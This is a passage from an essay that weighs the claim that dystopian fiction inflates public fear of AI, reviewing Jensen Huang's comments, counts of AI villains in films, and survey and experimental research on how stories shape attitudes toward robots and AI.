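### Huang and the other meaning of "science fiction"

Jensen Huang complained three times in the first seven months of 2026 about people who spread fear of AI, and each time he blamed other leaders. In January, he said on the *No Priors* podcast that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage by spreading a "science fiction narrative". He added that many of us grew up enjoying science fiction, perhaps hinting that these people got their ideas from novels, but he didn't develop the thought. TechSpot reports that he also conceded it would be too simplistic to dismiss either side entirely.

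*Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026) describes a spring interview in which Huang next blamed chief executives who start to believe that they know everything, rather than fiction. He acknowledged that they were trying to help, and he supported guard rails on AI. But he called it "ridiculous" to scare people with talk of an existential threat, the destruction of democracy or the loss of half of all entry-level jobs.

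By July he was less willing to make concessions. In his interview with Axios he told policymakers not to act on an imagined future "that is just not true — it's science fiction", plainly using "science fiction" to mean "false". He urged them to consult more than one or two chief executives, and not to restrict AI because of scenarios that have not materialised.

Huang's evidence fits that reading, because it concerns whether AI will destroy jobs and not whether films frighten people. He estimates that AI has created more than half a million jobs in the last few years, and data from the hiring site Indeed show rising demand for software engineers. He also distinguishes a job's task from its purpose. An engineer's task may be to write code, but the purpose is to solve problems. People imagine a fixed need for a billion lines of code a day, but he thinks the world could use a trillion.

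He has less to say about extinction. The fact that it hasn't happened can't settle how likely it is, because every disaster has that record until it happens.

Huang therefore belongs with the optimists who say that the fear is wrong. The only source he gives for ordinary people's fear is other executives. Someone could agree with everything he said in July and still think that *The Terminator* never left anyone with a lasting fear. Newspapers and commentators who cite his remarks as evidence against Hollywood are using them to support a claim he didn't make.

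### What the fear is supposed to cost

Optimists usually bring up fiction because they think the fear does practical harm. Thierer and Andreessen worry most about regulation, and they oppose the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities should hold back a new technology until its makers show that it is safe. Thierer says that the principle treats innovations as "guilty until proven innocent", and that extreme fears have already inspired such controls in the European Union. Andreessen goes much further and calls deaths "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but somebody slowed it down.

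Both of them use nuclear power as the precedent. Thierer relies on *Where Is My Flying Car?*, in which the scientist J. Storrs Hall argues that regulation badly slowed American progress in nuclear technology, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. Hall writes that when attitudes to nuclear power changed some fifty years ago, interest in nuclear physics collapsed, along with career prospects. Thierer fears that AI could lose talented people in the same way, and that they and the investors would go wherever they felt more welcome. He has China in mind as the competitor.

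If Hall is right, this is decent evidence that public hostility can deprive a society of a useful technology, but weak evidence that fiction is to blame. Thierer's account of Hall lists special interests, activists, trial lawyers, bureaucratic delay and a hostile press as the culprits, and does not mention films. To blame dystopian stories for bad AI laws, Thierer would have to show that the stories made people afraid and that this fear, rather than lobbying or some real accident, produced the laws. The nuclear example starts with a public that is already hostile, so it does not show that stories caused the hostility.

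The harms Huang lists have changed over the year. In January he said that when 90 per cent of the messaging is pessimistic, people are too scared to invest in making AI safer and more useful. Yet the TechSpot article that reported this also described Nvidia as the world's most valuable company, so investors had evidently still put a great deal of money into AI. Some kinds of investment may still have suffered, particularly in safety, but Huang gave no example.

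In the spring he worried about workers, saying it would be "hurtful" to talk every graduate out of software engineering if the country then needed more engineers than ever. The figures on demand support his point about the need for engineers, but he would also need to show that students are avoiding the field because of warnings about AI.

By July, Huang was saying that scaring workers and companies away from using AI was a greater danger than the disasters people warn about. That is true only if those disasters are very unlikely, which his opponents dispute.

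Some AI optimists admit that fear can have benefits. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford calls Frankenstein an enduring but misleading icon. But in *Fear Not The AI*, Benford (2015) also says that fear of plane and car crashes is a useful check on simple AI systems, and he is optimistic partly because he trusts the naysayers to keep AI from becoming Frankenstein.

*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) raises another possibility. Apocalyptic stories may well undermine confidence in useful AI, but they also let people examine a scenario and decide that it is unfounded. They can also lead people to consider a fear that had sounded too silly to discuss. Dark fiction might lower some fears and raise others, and a tally of its harms would have to include both effects.

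### Hopeful stories as a cure

If gloomy stories inflate fear of AI, more hopeful ones might reduce it. The novelist Neal Stephenson made a version of this argument in his 2011 essay "Innovation Starvation", where he complained that science fiction had lost the optimism of its golden age. He then worked with the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University to set up Project Hieroglyph, which supported writers willing to imagine a better future and produced a book in 2014 with almost twenty contributors. In 2018 the technology website The Verge supported ten writers through its Better Worlds project, which sought stories that "inspire hope". Film schemes include Google's AI on Screen and a competition run by XPRIZE, a foundation that awards prizes for technological advances.

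Thierer likes the idea but admits that the two writing projects attracted little public attention. He isn't surprised, because he thinks pessimism is more entertaining and always has been. He points out that even Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who all wrote positively about technology, had more success with their darker themes.

This admission is awkward for him. If audiences prefer dark stories, a sponsor can pay for hopeful ones but can't make many people watch them. That preference would also give Hollywood an innocent reason for its choices, so the supply of dystopian films may reflect what entertains people more than what they fear.

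Public attention doesn't show whether these stories calm people's fear of AI, since even a story with millions of readers might not reassure them. To find out, the sponsors would need to run a randomised test of the stories and ask participants about AI several weeks later. Thierer reports no such test of Project Hieroglyph or Better Worlds. The number of books and contributors shows that the money produced stories, but not whether the stories changed anyone's mind.

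Stories meant to reduce fear of AI could, if they work, reduce it too much. They would reassure people whether or not the facts justify it, so a sponsor who wants fear to match the facts should worry about them as much as about *The Terminator*.

The same centre in Arizona has a more modest scheme, Future Tense Fiction, that partly avoids this problem. Since 2016 the centre has used it to commission short fiction about possible futures. Finn (2025), in *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, explains that a good story about an invented device has to settle practical questions, such as whether it needs to be plugged in and what happens if you drop toast in it. Answering these questions makes writers and readers think about the device's indirect consequences, and following a character lets readers feel what it might be like to live with them. Such stories could end well or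 badly. They seem better suited to correcting misdirected fears than inflated ones, because they replace a vague monster with a specific machine and its problems.

### The people who profit from AI

The obvious objection to Andreessen and Huang is that they make money from AI. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*, notes that AI is central to many of the startups Andreessen invests in. The futurist Gerd Leonhard (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World"*, calls Andreessen's essay "self-serving" and lists other critics. One of them says that Andreessen wants people to put their faith in AI so that he can make a return on his investment. Huang gave his July interview at the opening of part of a Texas factory that makes AI systems for Nvidia, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*.

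The optimists' financial interest in AI does not show that they are mistaken. Critics can check their claims directly, for example by looking up any figures Huang cites on the hiring of engineers. Leonhard's reply disputes what Andreessen says about AI tutors, warfare and wages, but does not address whether films frighten people.

A speaker's motive matters more when he offers little evidence. Andreessen lists his heroes instead of citing sources, and Huang dismisses human extinction in a sentence. A reader who believes them is mostly trusting their judgement, and it is sensible to trust someone's judgement less when he has billions of dollars at stake.

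Both men raise the same objection against others. Huang said in January that chief executives who ask for more regulation are "deeply conflicted" and obviously advocating for themselves, and in July he suggested that some companies want rules that would favour them. Andreessen warns that big AI companies may use talk of risk to win a government-protected cartel. They may be right about their rivals, since the companies that warn loudest about AI also sell it. Huang is partly arguing with his own customers, since Nvidia supplies chips to Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers that have pressed Washington hardest to take the risks seriously.

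The objection also doesn't apply to everyone who claims that fiction inflates fear of AI. Darling had worked alongside roboticists for over a decade when she wrote her book, which may have made her sympathetic to them, but Andreessen's investments have no bearing on whether her argument about stories that compare robots to people is sound.

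## How much fiction about AI is dystopian

The claim that fiction inflates fear of AI assumes that fiction about AI is mostly dystopian. Many people treat this as obvious, and so does the Milken Institute essay. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) more cautiously describes dystopian AI tropes as "pervasive" in popular culture, which could be true even if most stories about AI were cheerful.

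Several researchers and film enthusiasts have sorted defined sets of works into categories by stated rules and counted the results, a method called content analysis. In the main counts of films, AI is a threat or a villain in two-fifths to two-thirds of the titles. The range is wide because people picked different films and asked different questions about them. For one reasonable question, the figure is only about 13 per cent.

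### Four hopes and four fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and sorted what people imagine AI doing into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

- **Immortality and inhumanity.** People hope that AI will let them live much longer, and fear that they will lose their identity in the process. In the film *Transcendence* (2014), a dying scientist's wife uploads his mind to a computer, and his friends doubt that the result is still him.
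- **Ease and obsolescence.** People hope for a life free of work, and fear becoming redundant. *R.U.R.*, with its robot workers and idle humans, contains both.
- **Gratification and alienation.** People hope that AI will fulfil their desires, and fear that humans will then have no use for each other. Gloria's attachment to Robbie, in Asimov's story, is a mild case.
- **Dominance and uprising.** People hope that AI will give them power over others, and fear that it will turn against them. Skynet is a military system before it is an enemy.

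Cave and Dihal argue that control links each hope to its fear. The link is clearest in the last pair, because a robot soldier is useful to its general only while it obeys. It is less obvious with Robbie, who does everything Gloria wants. If people lose control in a story like that, they lose it gradually and are happy to do so.

Uprising is the only one of the four fears that matches the Frankenstein complex as Asimov usually described it. A story can therefore be thoroughly dystopian even if no machine disobeys, and a count of robot rebellions would miss such a story.

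Cave and Dihal classified the things people imagine, and they listed a fear whether five works expressed it or two hundred did. Their pairs of hopes and fears therefore do not show that fiction is half hopeful and half fearful.

Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, arrived at a similarly balanced scheme using a different method. They searched the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) for films about robots and AI, found 113, and collected 565 pages of plot synopses. They used a text-analysis program called Alceste to group the synopses by vocabulary into six classes, which they named support, antagonist, relationship, production, rule and institution. From these they derived four ways of portraying AI, depending on whether it is an individual or a system and whether it acts for or against humanity.

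Two of the four kinds of portrayal are hostile, but this doesn't mean that half of all films portray AI as hostile. The distinction between individuals and systems is still useful, because the usual complaint about Hollywood concerns an individual armed robot, which is only one of the two hostile kinds. Some stories are hard to classify this way, such as Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", in which the Machines are a system that works for humanity by taking decisions away from it.

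### How often AI is the villain

The largest count is in *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, an article in Stat Significant, a newsletter that applies statistics to popular culture. The writer trained a model to find the films with an AI character among more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries and classify that character as humanity's friend or foe. The AI was a villain in roughly half of those films, and the share has stayed about the same for seventy years.

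AI characters became more common in the 1980s and again from the 2010s, and they now appear in nearly 15 per cent of mainstream films. If half of those characters are villains, about one recent film in fourteen has an AI villain. A regular filmgoer today probably sees more hostile machines than one in the 1970s did, but also more friendly ones.

The figure of one half is less exact than the size of the sample suggests. The article gives no error rate for the model. Plot summaries focus on what causes the trouble, so they may leave out helpful robots in the background and make AI look more villainous than it is on screen. Classifying AI as either friend or foe also doesn't suit a film like *Terminator 2* (1991), in which one machine protects a boy from another.

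The writer also reads too much into the result when he says that, according to mainstream entertainment, there is roughly a 50 per cent chance that AI will seek our annihilation. Many fictional AIs are foes without trying to wipe out humanity, such as a computer that traps one family in its house.

A smaller study by Nadine Hammele separates these cases. Kurpicz-Briki's *Threat, liberation and relationship* summarises Hammele's 2024 book, which covers feature films from Europe, North America and Australia between the 1970s and the 2010s. Hammele found three main kinds of story. In 29 films AI is a threat, to the whole of society in 15 and to individuals in 14. In 21 films an AI needs to escape from people who want to imprison, reprogram or destroy it. The remaining 20 are about relationships, mostly romantic.

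If no film belongs to two groups, threat stories make up 41 per cent of the total, and stories about threats to society as a whole make up only 21 per cent. The other stories aren't necessarily happy. Romances between people and AIs fail after a while, as do the relationships between parents and children. In the escape stories, the AI is good and the danger comes from people. Those films are closer to Mary Shelley's novel than to the Karloff version because they invite the audience to take the creature's side.

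Hammele also found that the kind of threat had changed, which a steady share of villains can hide. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the threats had more to do with physical strength and resilience, and by the 2010s with cunning, manipulation and networks.

Christopher Noessel, who writes about the technology in films and television, judged whether each story seemed to want its audience to feel good or bad about AI in *Untold AI* (2018), a series of posts on his website, Sci-fi Interfaces. Overall, the stories were slightly more negative than positive. The earliest were very negative, the 1960s were the most positive decade, and the long-run average has moved towards only slightly negative.

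This seems to conflict with the constant share in Stat Significant's article, but both could be right. A film with an evil computer can still be friendlier in tone if it also has a likeable robot. Noessel's sample probably also includes few titles from the early decades, so one or two grim films could make a whole period look hostile.

None of this shows whether fiction treats AI worse than other kinds of character. Most thrillers have a human villain, but that isn't evidence that cinema is biased against humans. The figure of one half would be more informative alongside the same figure for fictional aliens, business executives or government agents. If executives were villains in 80 per cent of the films that feature them, for example, fiction would seem to treat AI comparatively well.

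### Threats and catastrophes

A film in which AI nearly destroys the world could count as dystopian because of the danger or as hopeful because of the ending. This choice greatly changes the share of films that count as dystopian. For example, in *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom* (2026), Boyd sorted 157 films by outcome. In 81 of them, AI becomes dangerous but somebody stops it. In 56, it causes no catastrophe that could end humanity. In the other 20, the machines win, and humanity ends up extinct, enslaved or otherwise permanently worse off.

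Three people could ask different questions about the same 157 films and get very different answers.

| Question | Films | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI destroy humanity or defeat it for good? | 20 | 13% |
| Does AI become a serious threat, whether or not anyone stops it? | 101 | 64% |
| Does humanity come through without a final catastrophe? | 137 | 87% |

Nearly two-thirds of these films show AI as a grave threat, but humanity survives in almost nine out of ten, so the same films can be used to criticise Hollywood or to defend it.

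Boyd's figures are better as an illustration than as evidence. He is a science-fiction author writing for an entertainment site, and his article is inconsistent. He mentions 61 films in one place and 157 in another. He says that about one film in nine ends in doom, but his table shows about one in eight. He also defines a category for threats that are ongoing when the film ends, but the table has no row for it. The dataset may have grown after he wrote parts of the text.

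The inflation claim's definition of dystopian fiction includes stories in which AI ruins only the characters' lives, so most stories in which the threat is averted count as dystopian. Boyd puts *2001: A Space Odyssey* in the averted group, and humanity does survive, but HAL kills most of the crew. Under this definition, the dystopian share is therefore much nearer to 64 per cent than to 13 per cent.

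The figure isn't exactly 64 per cent, because some of the films without doom are also bleak. *Blade Runner* (1982) is set in a world of corporate power and environmental decay, where people treat artificial humans as disposable. In *WALL-E* (2008), humanity has abandoned an Earth covered in rubbish. Neither film blames AI for the state of the world. Anyone who counts dystopian films with robots will include both, as Thierer did with *WALL-E*, but they are weak evidence that cinema presents AI as the danger.

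*Her* (2013) is harder to classify, and two careful people could easily disagree about it. A lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, which outgrows him and leaves. Nobody dies, and the man might even be better off for having known her. Boyd puts the film in the "no doom" category but thinks it expresses a deep fear that the things we build may be able to grow more than we can.

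### Who picks the stories

Any count of dystopian fiction about AI depends on the list of works, and people rarely compile such lists to measure how common dystopias are. In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) set out to map the variety of fictional AI. They worked with seven experts from a Japanese association of science-fiction writers, six of them critics, who chose 115 AIs from works published between 1912 and 2019. Of these AIs, 93 came from novels and only seven from films.

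The researchers scored the AIs from 0 to 1 on traits such as friendliness, consciousness, language and human shape. They then ran a cluster analysis, which groups items with similar scores, and settled on four types.

| Type | Number | Description | Average friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | Conscious characters in human form, such as Astro Boy | 0.84 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Networked systems that often run facilities | 0.82 |
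| Machine | 18 | Inflexible devices with little understanding or ability to learn | 0.58 |
| Buddy | 26 | Vehicles and equipment that work alongside people | 0.56 |

Weighted by group size, the average friendliness is about 0.73, which suggests that fictional AIs are fairly friendly overall, though individual AIs vary widely. The differences in friendliness between the types were not statistically significant. The analysis grouped the AIs by all their traits together, so a murderous computer can be in the same group as a helpful one because both run on a network and speak well. Skynet, for example, belongs to the infrastructure group, which has an average friendliness of 0.82, and HAL belongs to the buddy group.

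The selection rules are the more serious obstacle to using these scores here. The experts had to cover different periods and media, and prefer influential or unusual works. Where several AIs were alike, they were supposed to keep only the original. If fifty writers copied another writer's new kind of killer robot, the list would include only the first one. These rules are sensible for mapping the range of ideas, but they remove the repetition that the inflation claim is about.

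Comparing 0.73 with the film counts therefore doesn't establish that novels portray AI more favorably than films do, because the sample differs from the film samples in its selection rules and the countries it covers. Japan published 55 of the works and the United States 52, and Osawa and colleagues warn that other countries might show different patterns. Novels may still be more favorable, since they have more room for a machine's point of view and don't need huge audiences to pay for special effects.

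Most of the film counts lean heavily towards English-speaking countries. Of the 120 films and television shows in Noessel's survey, 103 came at least partly from the United States, and Sci-fi Interfaces acknowledges a probable bias towards English. This skew hardly matters for an argument about American audiences, but it makes the results a poor guide to fiction about AI in general.

The definition of AI also affects which works are on the list. Hammele used a narrow one that excluded cyborgs, robots from other planets and other artificially created beings. Under that rule, neither Frankenstein's creature nor Čapek's robots would qualify. A search for the label "artificial intelligence" can also miss stories from before the term existed.

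In *AI movies and dystopian/utopian futures*, Andrew Maynard, who studies emerging technologies at Arizona State University and posts as 2020science (2026), says he could not find a good database of films in which AI helps to bring about a dystopia or a utopia, so he made one. It contains 169 feature films from 31 countries, released between 1927 and 2026, and AI is a main driver of the plot in every one. He sorts their futures into eight categories, which allow for outcomes between utopia and dystopia.

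Maynard's rule probably makes his list darker than a list of all films with robots in them, because a robot that drives the plot tends to do so by causing trouble, while a friendly one may have only a minor role. Even so, he titled his essay about the films "AI movies may be less dystopian than we think". People may misjudge the balance partly because they assume that other AI films resemble the first one they think of. Most of us probably think of *The Terminator* before *Short Circuit*, a 1986 comedy about a lovable robot.

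### Counting viewers instead of titles

All these counts give an obscure film the same weight as a blockbuster, so they are poor evidence for a claim about the public.

Suppose that studios release ten films about AI in a year. Nine are gentle and sell a million tickets each, and one is about a murderous computer and sells 41 million. Only 10 per cent of the films are dark, but the dark film accounts for 82 per cent of the 50 million tickets sold. If the hit were a comedy and the other nine were horror films, 90 per cent of the films would be dark, but they would account for only 18 per cent of the tickets.

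Studying only famous films is one way to get closer to what people actually watch. *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (Valdivia Alonso, 2026) examines nine films, each with at least 200,000 votes from IMDb users. The dystopian live-action films among them are pessimistic about technology and have received sustained attention. In films where AI rebels, it tends to be an independent general intelligence, able to do many kinds of task, and the films tend to be very violent. But the nine also include mixed futures in which people and AI live together, especially where the AI has a caring or managerial role and violence is limited.

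So not all of the most-watched films are hostile, though the dark ones have remained popular. Valdivia Alonso chose the nine films as an illustration, and nine is too few to give a reliable percentage. IMDb votes are also an imperfect measure of an audience, because they come from people who choose to rate films.

A somewhat larger sample of popular films leans slightly the other way. Oliveira and Yadollahi analysed 34 well-known films and franchises with social robots, the kind that interact with people. They found that the robots tend to have either extreme social skills or violent and destructive motives, and that their relationships with humans are usually friendships or feuds. The sociable portrayals were slightly more common. This is partly a result of studying social robots, since a film about a hostile defence network might not qualify. Still, it counts against the idea that only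 obscure stories about AI are gentle.

Noessel suspects that film enthusiasts think worse of robots than the general public does. If he is right, the reason may be that enthusiasts also watch lesser-known films and that those are darker than the hits. In that case, weighting films by audience size would make the fiction look friendlier. This explanation is only a guess, and enthusiasts differ from other people in many other ways.

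A proper calculation would weight each film's classification by the number of people who saw it, including on television and at home. The box-office information that Peiro and colleagues gathered for their 113 films would help, but ticket sales would still understate how widely the most famous images spread. Millions of people who have never watched *The Terminator* would recognise its metal skeleton, partly because newspapers keep printing it beside articles about real robots. Including those pictures would probably make the result more dystopian, because an illustrator who wants a striking image of AI is less likely to choose a robot doing housework.

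### Why machines in stories go wrong

The share of dark stories is high, whatever its exact size, because plots need conflict, and a program that sorts invoices correctly for thirty years provides little. Hermann (2023) argues that the wish to tell dramatic stories leads writers to certain kinds of AI, such as humanoid robots and all-powerful systems, more than AI itself inspires the drama.

The same need explains the most common outcome in Boyd's table. A threat to humanity raises the stakes, and stopping it provides an ending. Boyd points out that total doom is hard to turn into a franchise and hard to send audiences home with, so the hero destroys the robot, crashes the ship or uploads a virus.

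A large number of dangerous machines in fiction is therefore poor evidence that writers dislike AI. Hermann adds that fictional AI can be a metaphor for other social issues. A story about an artificial person who escapes from its owner may be mainly about slavery, but a content analysis will still count it as a story about AI.

Hollywood films could still inflate fear of AI even if they show it as dangerous only because stories need conflict. Viewers see the same killer robot whether the screenwriter believes in the threat or just needed one for the plot. The need for conflict matters more for the hopeful stories that Thierer and others favour, because even those need something to go wrong, and the AI is the easiest choice.

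### How far the first step holds

The claim that fiction about AI is almost exclusively dystopian is false. The evidence suggests that about half of films about AI are dystopian. The share is higher if we count every story with a serious threat from AI, and much lower if we count only those in which the threat wins. On the broad definition used here, most fiction about AI is probably dystopian, by a modest margin, at least in American and European cinema. There is no good estimate for novels or for fiction weighted by its audience.

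That is enough for a cautious version of the inflation claim, which requires only a large and steady supply of frightening machines. But a typical viewer has also seen many friendly robots, and counting films can't show which kind has the stronger effect.

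## Whether films and stories about AI make people more afraid

The claim that fiction inflates fear of AI holds only if individual viewers become more afraid of AI because of what they watch, and if that added fear lasts more than a short time. Researchers have looked for this effect mainly in surveys, which have produced conflicting results. They have also run a few experiments, but these used either friendly robots or no film.

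Almost all the evidence predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Few respondents had used a chatbot of that kind, so most of the results apply to an earlier public that knew about AI mostly secondhand.

### Asking people what influenced them

In March 2025, Negi, Negi and colleagues asked 151 students at the Central University of Jammu in northern India whether science-fiction films had significantly affected their views of AI, and 67.5 per cent agreed or strongly agreed (*Shaping Machines in Our Image*, 2026). The paper's abstract calls the films "a primary influence" on these students, which goes beyond what the survey asked, since a film can significantly affect someone's views without being one of the main influences on them.

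About 21 of the students said they never watched science-fiction films, but only about 8 disagreed that such films had influenced them. So at least about 13 students who never watch these films did not deny being influenced by them. They may have picked up images of AI from trailers or friends, or chosen the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

Even careful people can't answer this question well, because they would need to know how afraid of AI they would be if they had never seen a film about it. They can only guess, and they tend to pick causes that are easy to remember. *The Terminator* is easier to remember than forty short news items about automation, even if the news items had more effect on their fear. Asking about films also makes people think of films, so students who agreed about films might have agreed just as readily about teachers or newspapers.

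Films can also influence people without making them afraid. When Negi and colleagues asked students whether science-fiction films create fear among the public, the average answer was 2.64 out of 5, a little below neutral. The students agreed more that the films help people understand and adopt AI, with an average of 3.62. Anyone who trusts what these students say about the influence of films should presumably trust these answers too. However, two-thirds of the students studied computing, so they are an unusual group.

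Opponents of the inflation claim have the same problem with self-reports. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human control, and summarised the results for Good Authority in 2018. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. They gave philosophical, moral and tactical reasons, and Young and Carpenter think most people fear the weapons themselves. They may be right, but someone who got the fear from a film could still give a moral reason for it and sincerely believe it was the real one.

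### Comparing heavy and light viewers

Researchers can measure people's viewing and their fear separately instead of asking them to explain themselves. Liang and Lee (2017) did this with the Chapman Survey of American Fears, which 1,541 adults from a nationally representative panel completed in May 2015. People who watched more science fiction were slightly more afraid of robots and AI. *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, a research review by Duan, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024), gives the correlation as 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

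A correlation of 0.06 is tiny. If we divided Americans into a half that watches more science fiction and a half that watches less, roughly 52 per cent of the heavier viewers would be in the more fearful half of the population, against 48 per cent of the lighter viewers.

The true link may be somewhat stronger, because the survey measured viewing crudely. A single question covered fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies as well as science fiction, so someone who often watched vampire films but never science fiction would count as a heavy viewer.

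People's other fears predicted their fear of robots and AI better than science fiction did. The correlation was 0.25 for fear of loneliness and 0.23 for fear of unemployment. The link with unemployment makes sense, because people who dread losing work may also dread machines that might take their jobs. The link with loneliness, about four times as strong as the one with science fiction, is harder to explain. One plausible explanation is that some people are more fearful in general, or readier to admit fear. Liang and Lee adjusted their results for sex, age, education, income and employment, but none of these measures how fearful a person is in general.

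People choose what they watch, so viewers of films about killer robots may be more uneasy about AI than non-viewers even if the films have no effect on anyone. Suppose that 60 of 100 people who are already uneasy about AI watch such films, perhaps because the subject interests them, but only 40 of 100 people who feel no unease do. A survey would then find that 60 per cent of viewers were uneasy, compared with 40 per cent of non-viewers.

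Self-selection can also hide a real effect. Suppose science-fiction fans like technology and start with an average fear of 3 out of 10. Years of dark films raise this to 4. Other people, who seldom watch such films, average 5. The films have made the fans more afraid, but a survey would show that fans are less afraid than other people, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the films are reassuring.

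Some surveys find that science fiction fans are more favourable to AI. In a University of Delaware survey, 67 per cent of Americans who frequently watch science fiction thought that we should do more to develop AI, compared with 55 per cent of those who don't watch it. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society. A person can want more AI and still fear it, but the result gives some reason to doubt that science fiction turns its audience against the technology.

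Older people showed a similar pattern with robots. In *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016) asked 379 adults, whose average age was 66, to list up to three films they remembered that had a robot in them. The more films people listed, the less anxious they were about robots. Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots* adds that this seemed to hold even when the robots were not friendly helpers. Some of the robots people recalled most were from *The Terminator*.

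This is another correlation, though people sometimes read it as a test of what films do to viewers. The survey compares people who listed one, two or three films, and it included nobody who had seen none. A 70-year-old who can name three robot films probably likes robots more than someone of the same age who can name only one. They may also have a better memory and feel more confident about learning to use a new machine.

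### Believing what the films show

How realistic people find fictional AI may matter more than how much of it they watch. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020. Respondents who thought that films, television and video games portray AI realistically were more likely to see AIs as apocalyptic robots or possible emotional partners than to imagine them taking jobs or spying on people.

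Someone who already expects a robot apocalypse will find *The Terminator* realistic for that reason, so a link between taking films seriously and expecting an apocalypse doesn't show that people learned to expect it from films, even if that is the obvious reading. Asking whether films portray AI accurately is also close to asking whether AI could behave as it does in films.

Nader and colleagues also looked at people who named entertainment as one of their sources of information about AI. According to Duan and colleagues, these people were 1.39 times more likely to believe that AI could take their jobs, and the figure for surveillance was the same. If this is an odds ratio, the measure that Nader and colleagues planned to use, the gap is modest. For example, 58 per cent of these people might hold a belief that 50 per cent of the others held. Most people in the survey were optimistic about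 AI.

Duan and colleagues nevertheless conclude from their review that negative portrayals "significantly increase" fear and anxiety. Their evidence is much too weak to support that conclusion. They list nine studies, though they sometimes say eight, and don't describe any of them as a randomised experiment. One is Cave and Dihal's classification of hopes and fears, which covers stories, not audiences. Another analyses newspaper coverage of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. They also credit Liang and Lee's finding, that 26 per cent of people had a heightened fear of robots and AI, to a 2011 paper on the ethics of robotics. Without these studies, the case that fiction increases fear depends heavily on the correlation of 0.06.

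Duan and colleagues say that the research has methodological limitations and that the relationship isn't straightforward, but their abstract is worded more confidently.

### Following the same people over time

Researchers can partly address the self-selection problem by surveying the same people twice. If a fan's love of technology stays constant, it can't easily explain a change in their opinion of AI.

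In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) tracked support for AI among a national panel of Americans during 2020. People's use of technology news predicted how their support changed. Science-fiction viewing did not predict the change by itself, but only in combination with other habits, such as following the news or talking about technology.

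The news coverage of AI that Brewer and colleagues examined was fairly hopeful, with 55 per cent presenting AI as a means of social progress and 33 per cent as a danger that might get out of control. They expected people who followed such news to find friendly fictional machines more convincing and hostile ones less so. If they are right, the same film could have a different effect when news coverage is gloomier.

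This is better evidence than a single survey, but the panel covered only about six months. If films had made someone afraid of AI by age 15, that fear would be in both sets of answers and would not show up as a change. People's circumstances can also change between surveys. A person who loses a job to automation might come to dislike AI and start watching darker films.

### Experiments with friendly robots

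In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues avoided the self-selection problem by randomly assigning 56 students to watch one of two films from 2012. In *Robot & Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his service robot. *Safety Not Guaranteed* has no robots and follows journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine.

Afterwards, the students used five-point scales to rate how clear an idea they had of robots that help elderly people, and how willing they would be to use one. Those who had watched *Robot & Frank* scored one point higher on clarity. About 16 days later, the difference was still 0.97 points. One film can therefore affect how people think about robots for at least two weeks.

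Watching *Robot & Frank* had no clear effect on whether students wanted a robot. Willingness was 0.16 points higher right after the film and 0.12 points higher two weeks later, but either difference could easily be due to chance. With so few students, the true effect right after the film could plausibly be anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two-thirds. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a robot may attract some people and put others off.

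The researchers put more emphasis on an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robots felt that robots fitted better with their own principles, and those students were more willing to use one. But only the choice of film was randomly assigned, so the later links in this chain are correlations. Students who already liked robots would probably have given the same pattern of answers.

Another experiment tested the effect of a story instead of a film, using a real robot. In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, Mara and Appel (2015) recruited 75 people to meet Telenoid, a humanlike robot the size of a puppet. Beforehand, some read a short science-fiction story about it, some read an information leaflet, and the rest read nothing. Those who read the story found the robot significantly less eerie than either of the other groups did.

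*Tell Me Your Story, Robot*, by Mara, Appel and colleagues, describes the same experiment in more detail. Visitors to a museum in Linz, Austria, each sat on a sofa with the talking robot on their lap for five minutes, then rated it on seven-point scales.

| What visitors read first | Usefulness of the robot | Willingness to own and use one |
|---|---|---|
| A science-fiction story | 5.24 | 3.95 |
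| An information leaflet | 4.50 | 2.74 |
| Nothing | 3.92 | 2.94 |

These are fairly large differences for a single page of text. The type of introduction accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in perceived usefulness and 11 per cent of the variation in willingness, and Mara and colleagues say eeriness followed a similar pattern. Even so, people who had read the story were only about neutral on having a Telenoid at home, scoring near the scale's midpoint of 4.

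The robot was also controlled by a museum employee, not an AI. The employee spoke through it, asking visitors questions such as how they had travelled there. The story was kindly, with Telenoid helping two people talk to each other. Visitors gave their ratings straight after the meeting, so nobody knows how they felt about robots a month later.

If a kind story can make a robot less eerie, a cruel one might make it more so. Appel and colleagues suspect that films in which technology is a dangerous result of human arrogance might have had a more negative effect. That is reasonable, but the effects of kind and cruel stories may not mirror each other. The Telenoid story may have helped partly because it gave people a story, of any kind, to associate with a very strange object. *The Terminator* also makes robots less strange, even though it shows them as dangerous.

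### Reminders of killer robots

Experiments with hostile machines have mostly used words and pictures. In their survey about autonomous weapons, Young and Carpenter asked people which of several science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half the sample got these questions before the ones about weapons, so that they would have science fiction in mind, and the other half got them afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

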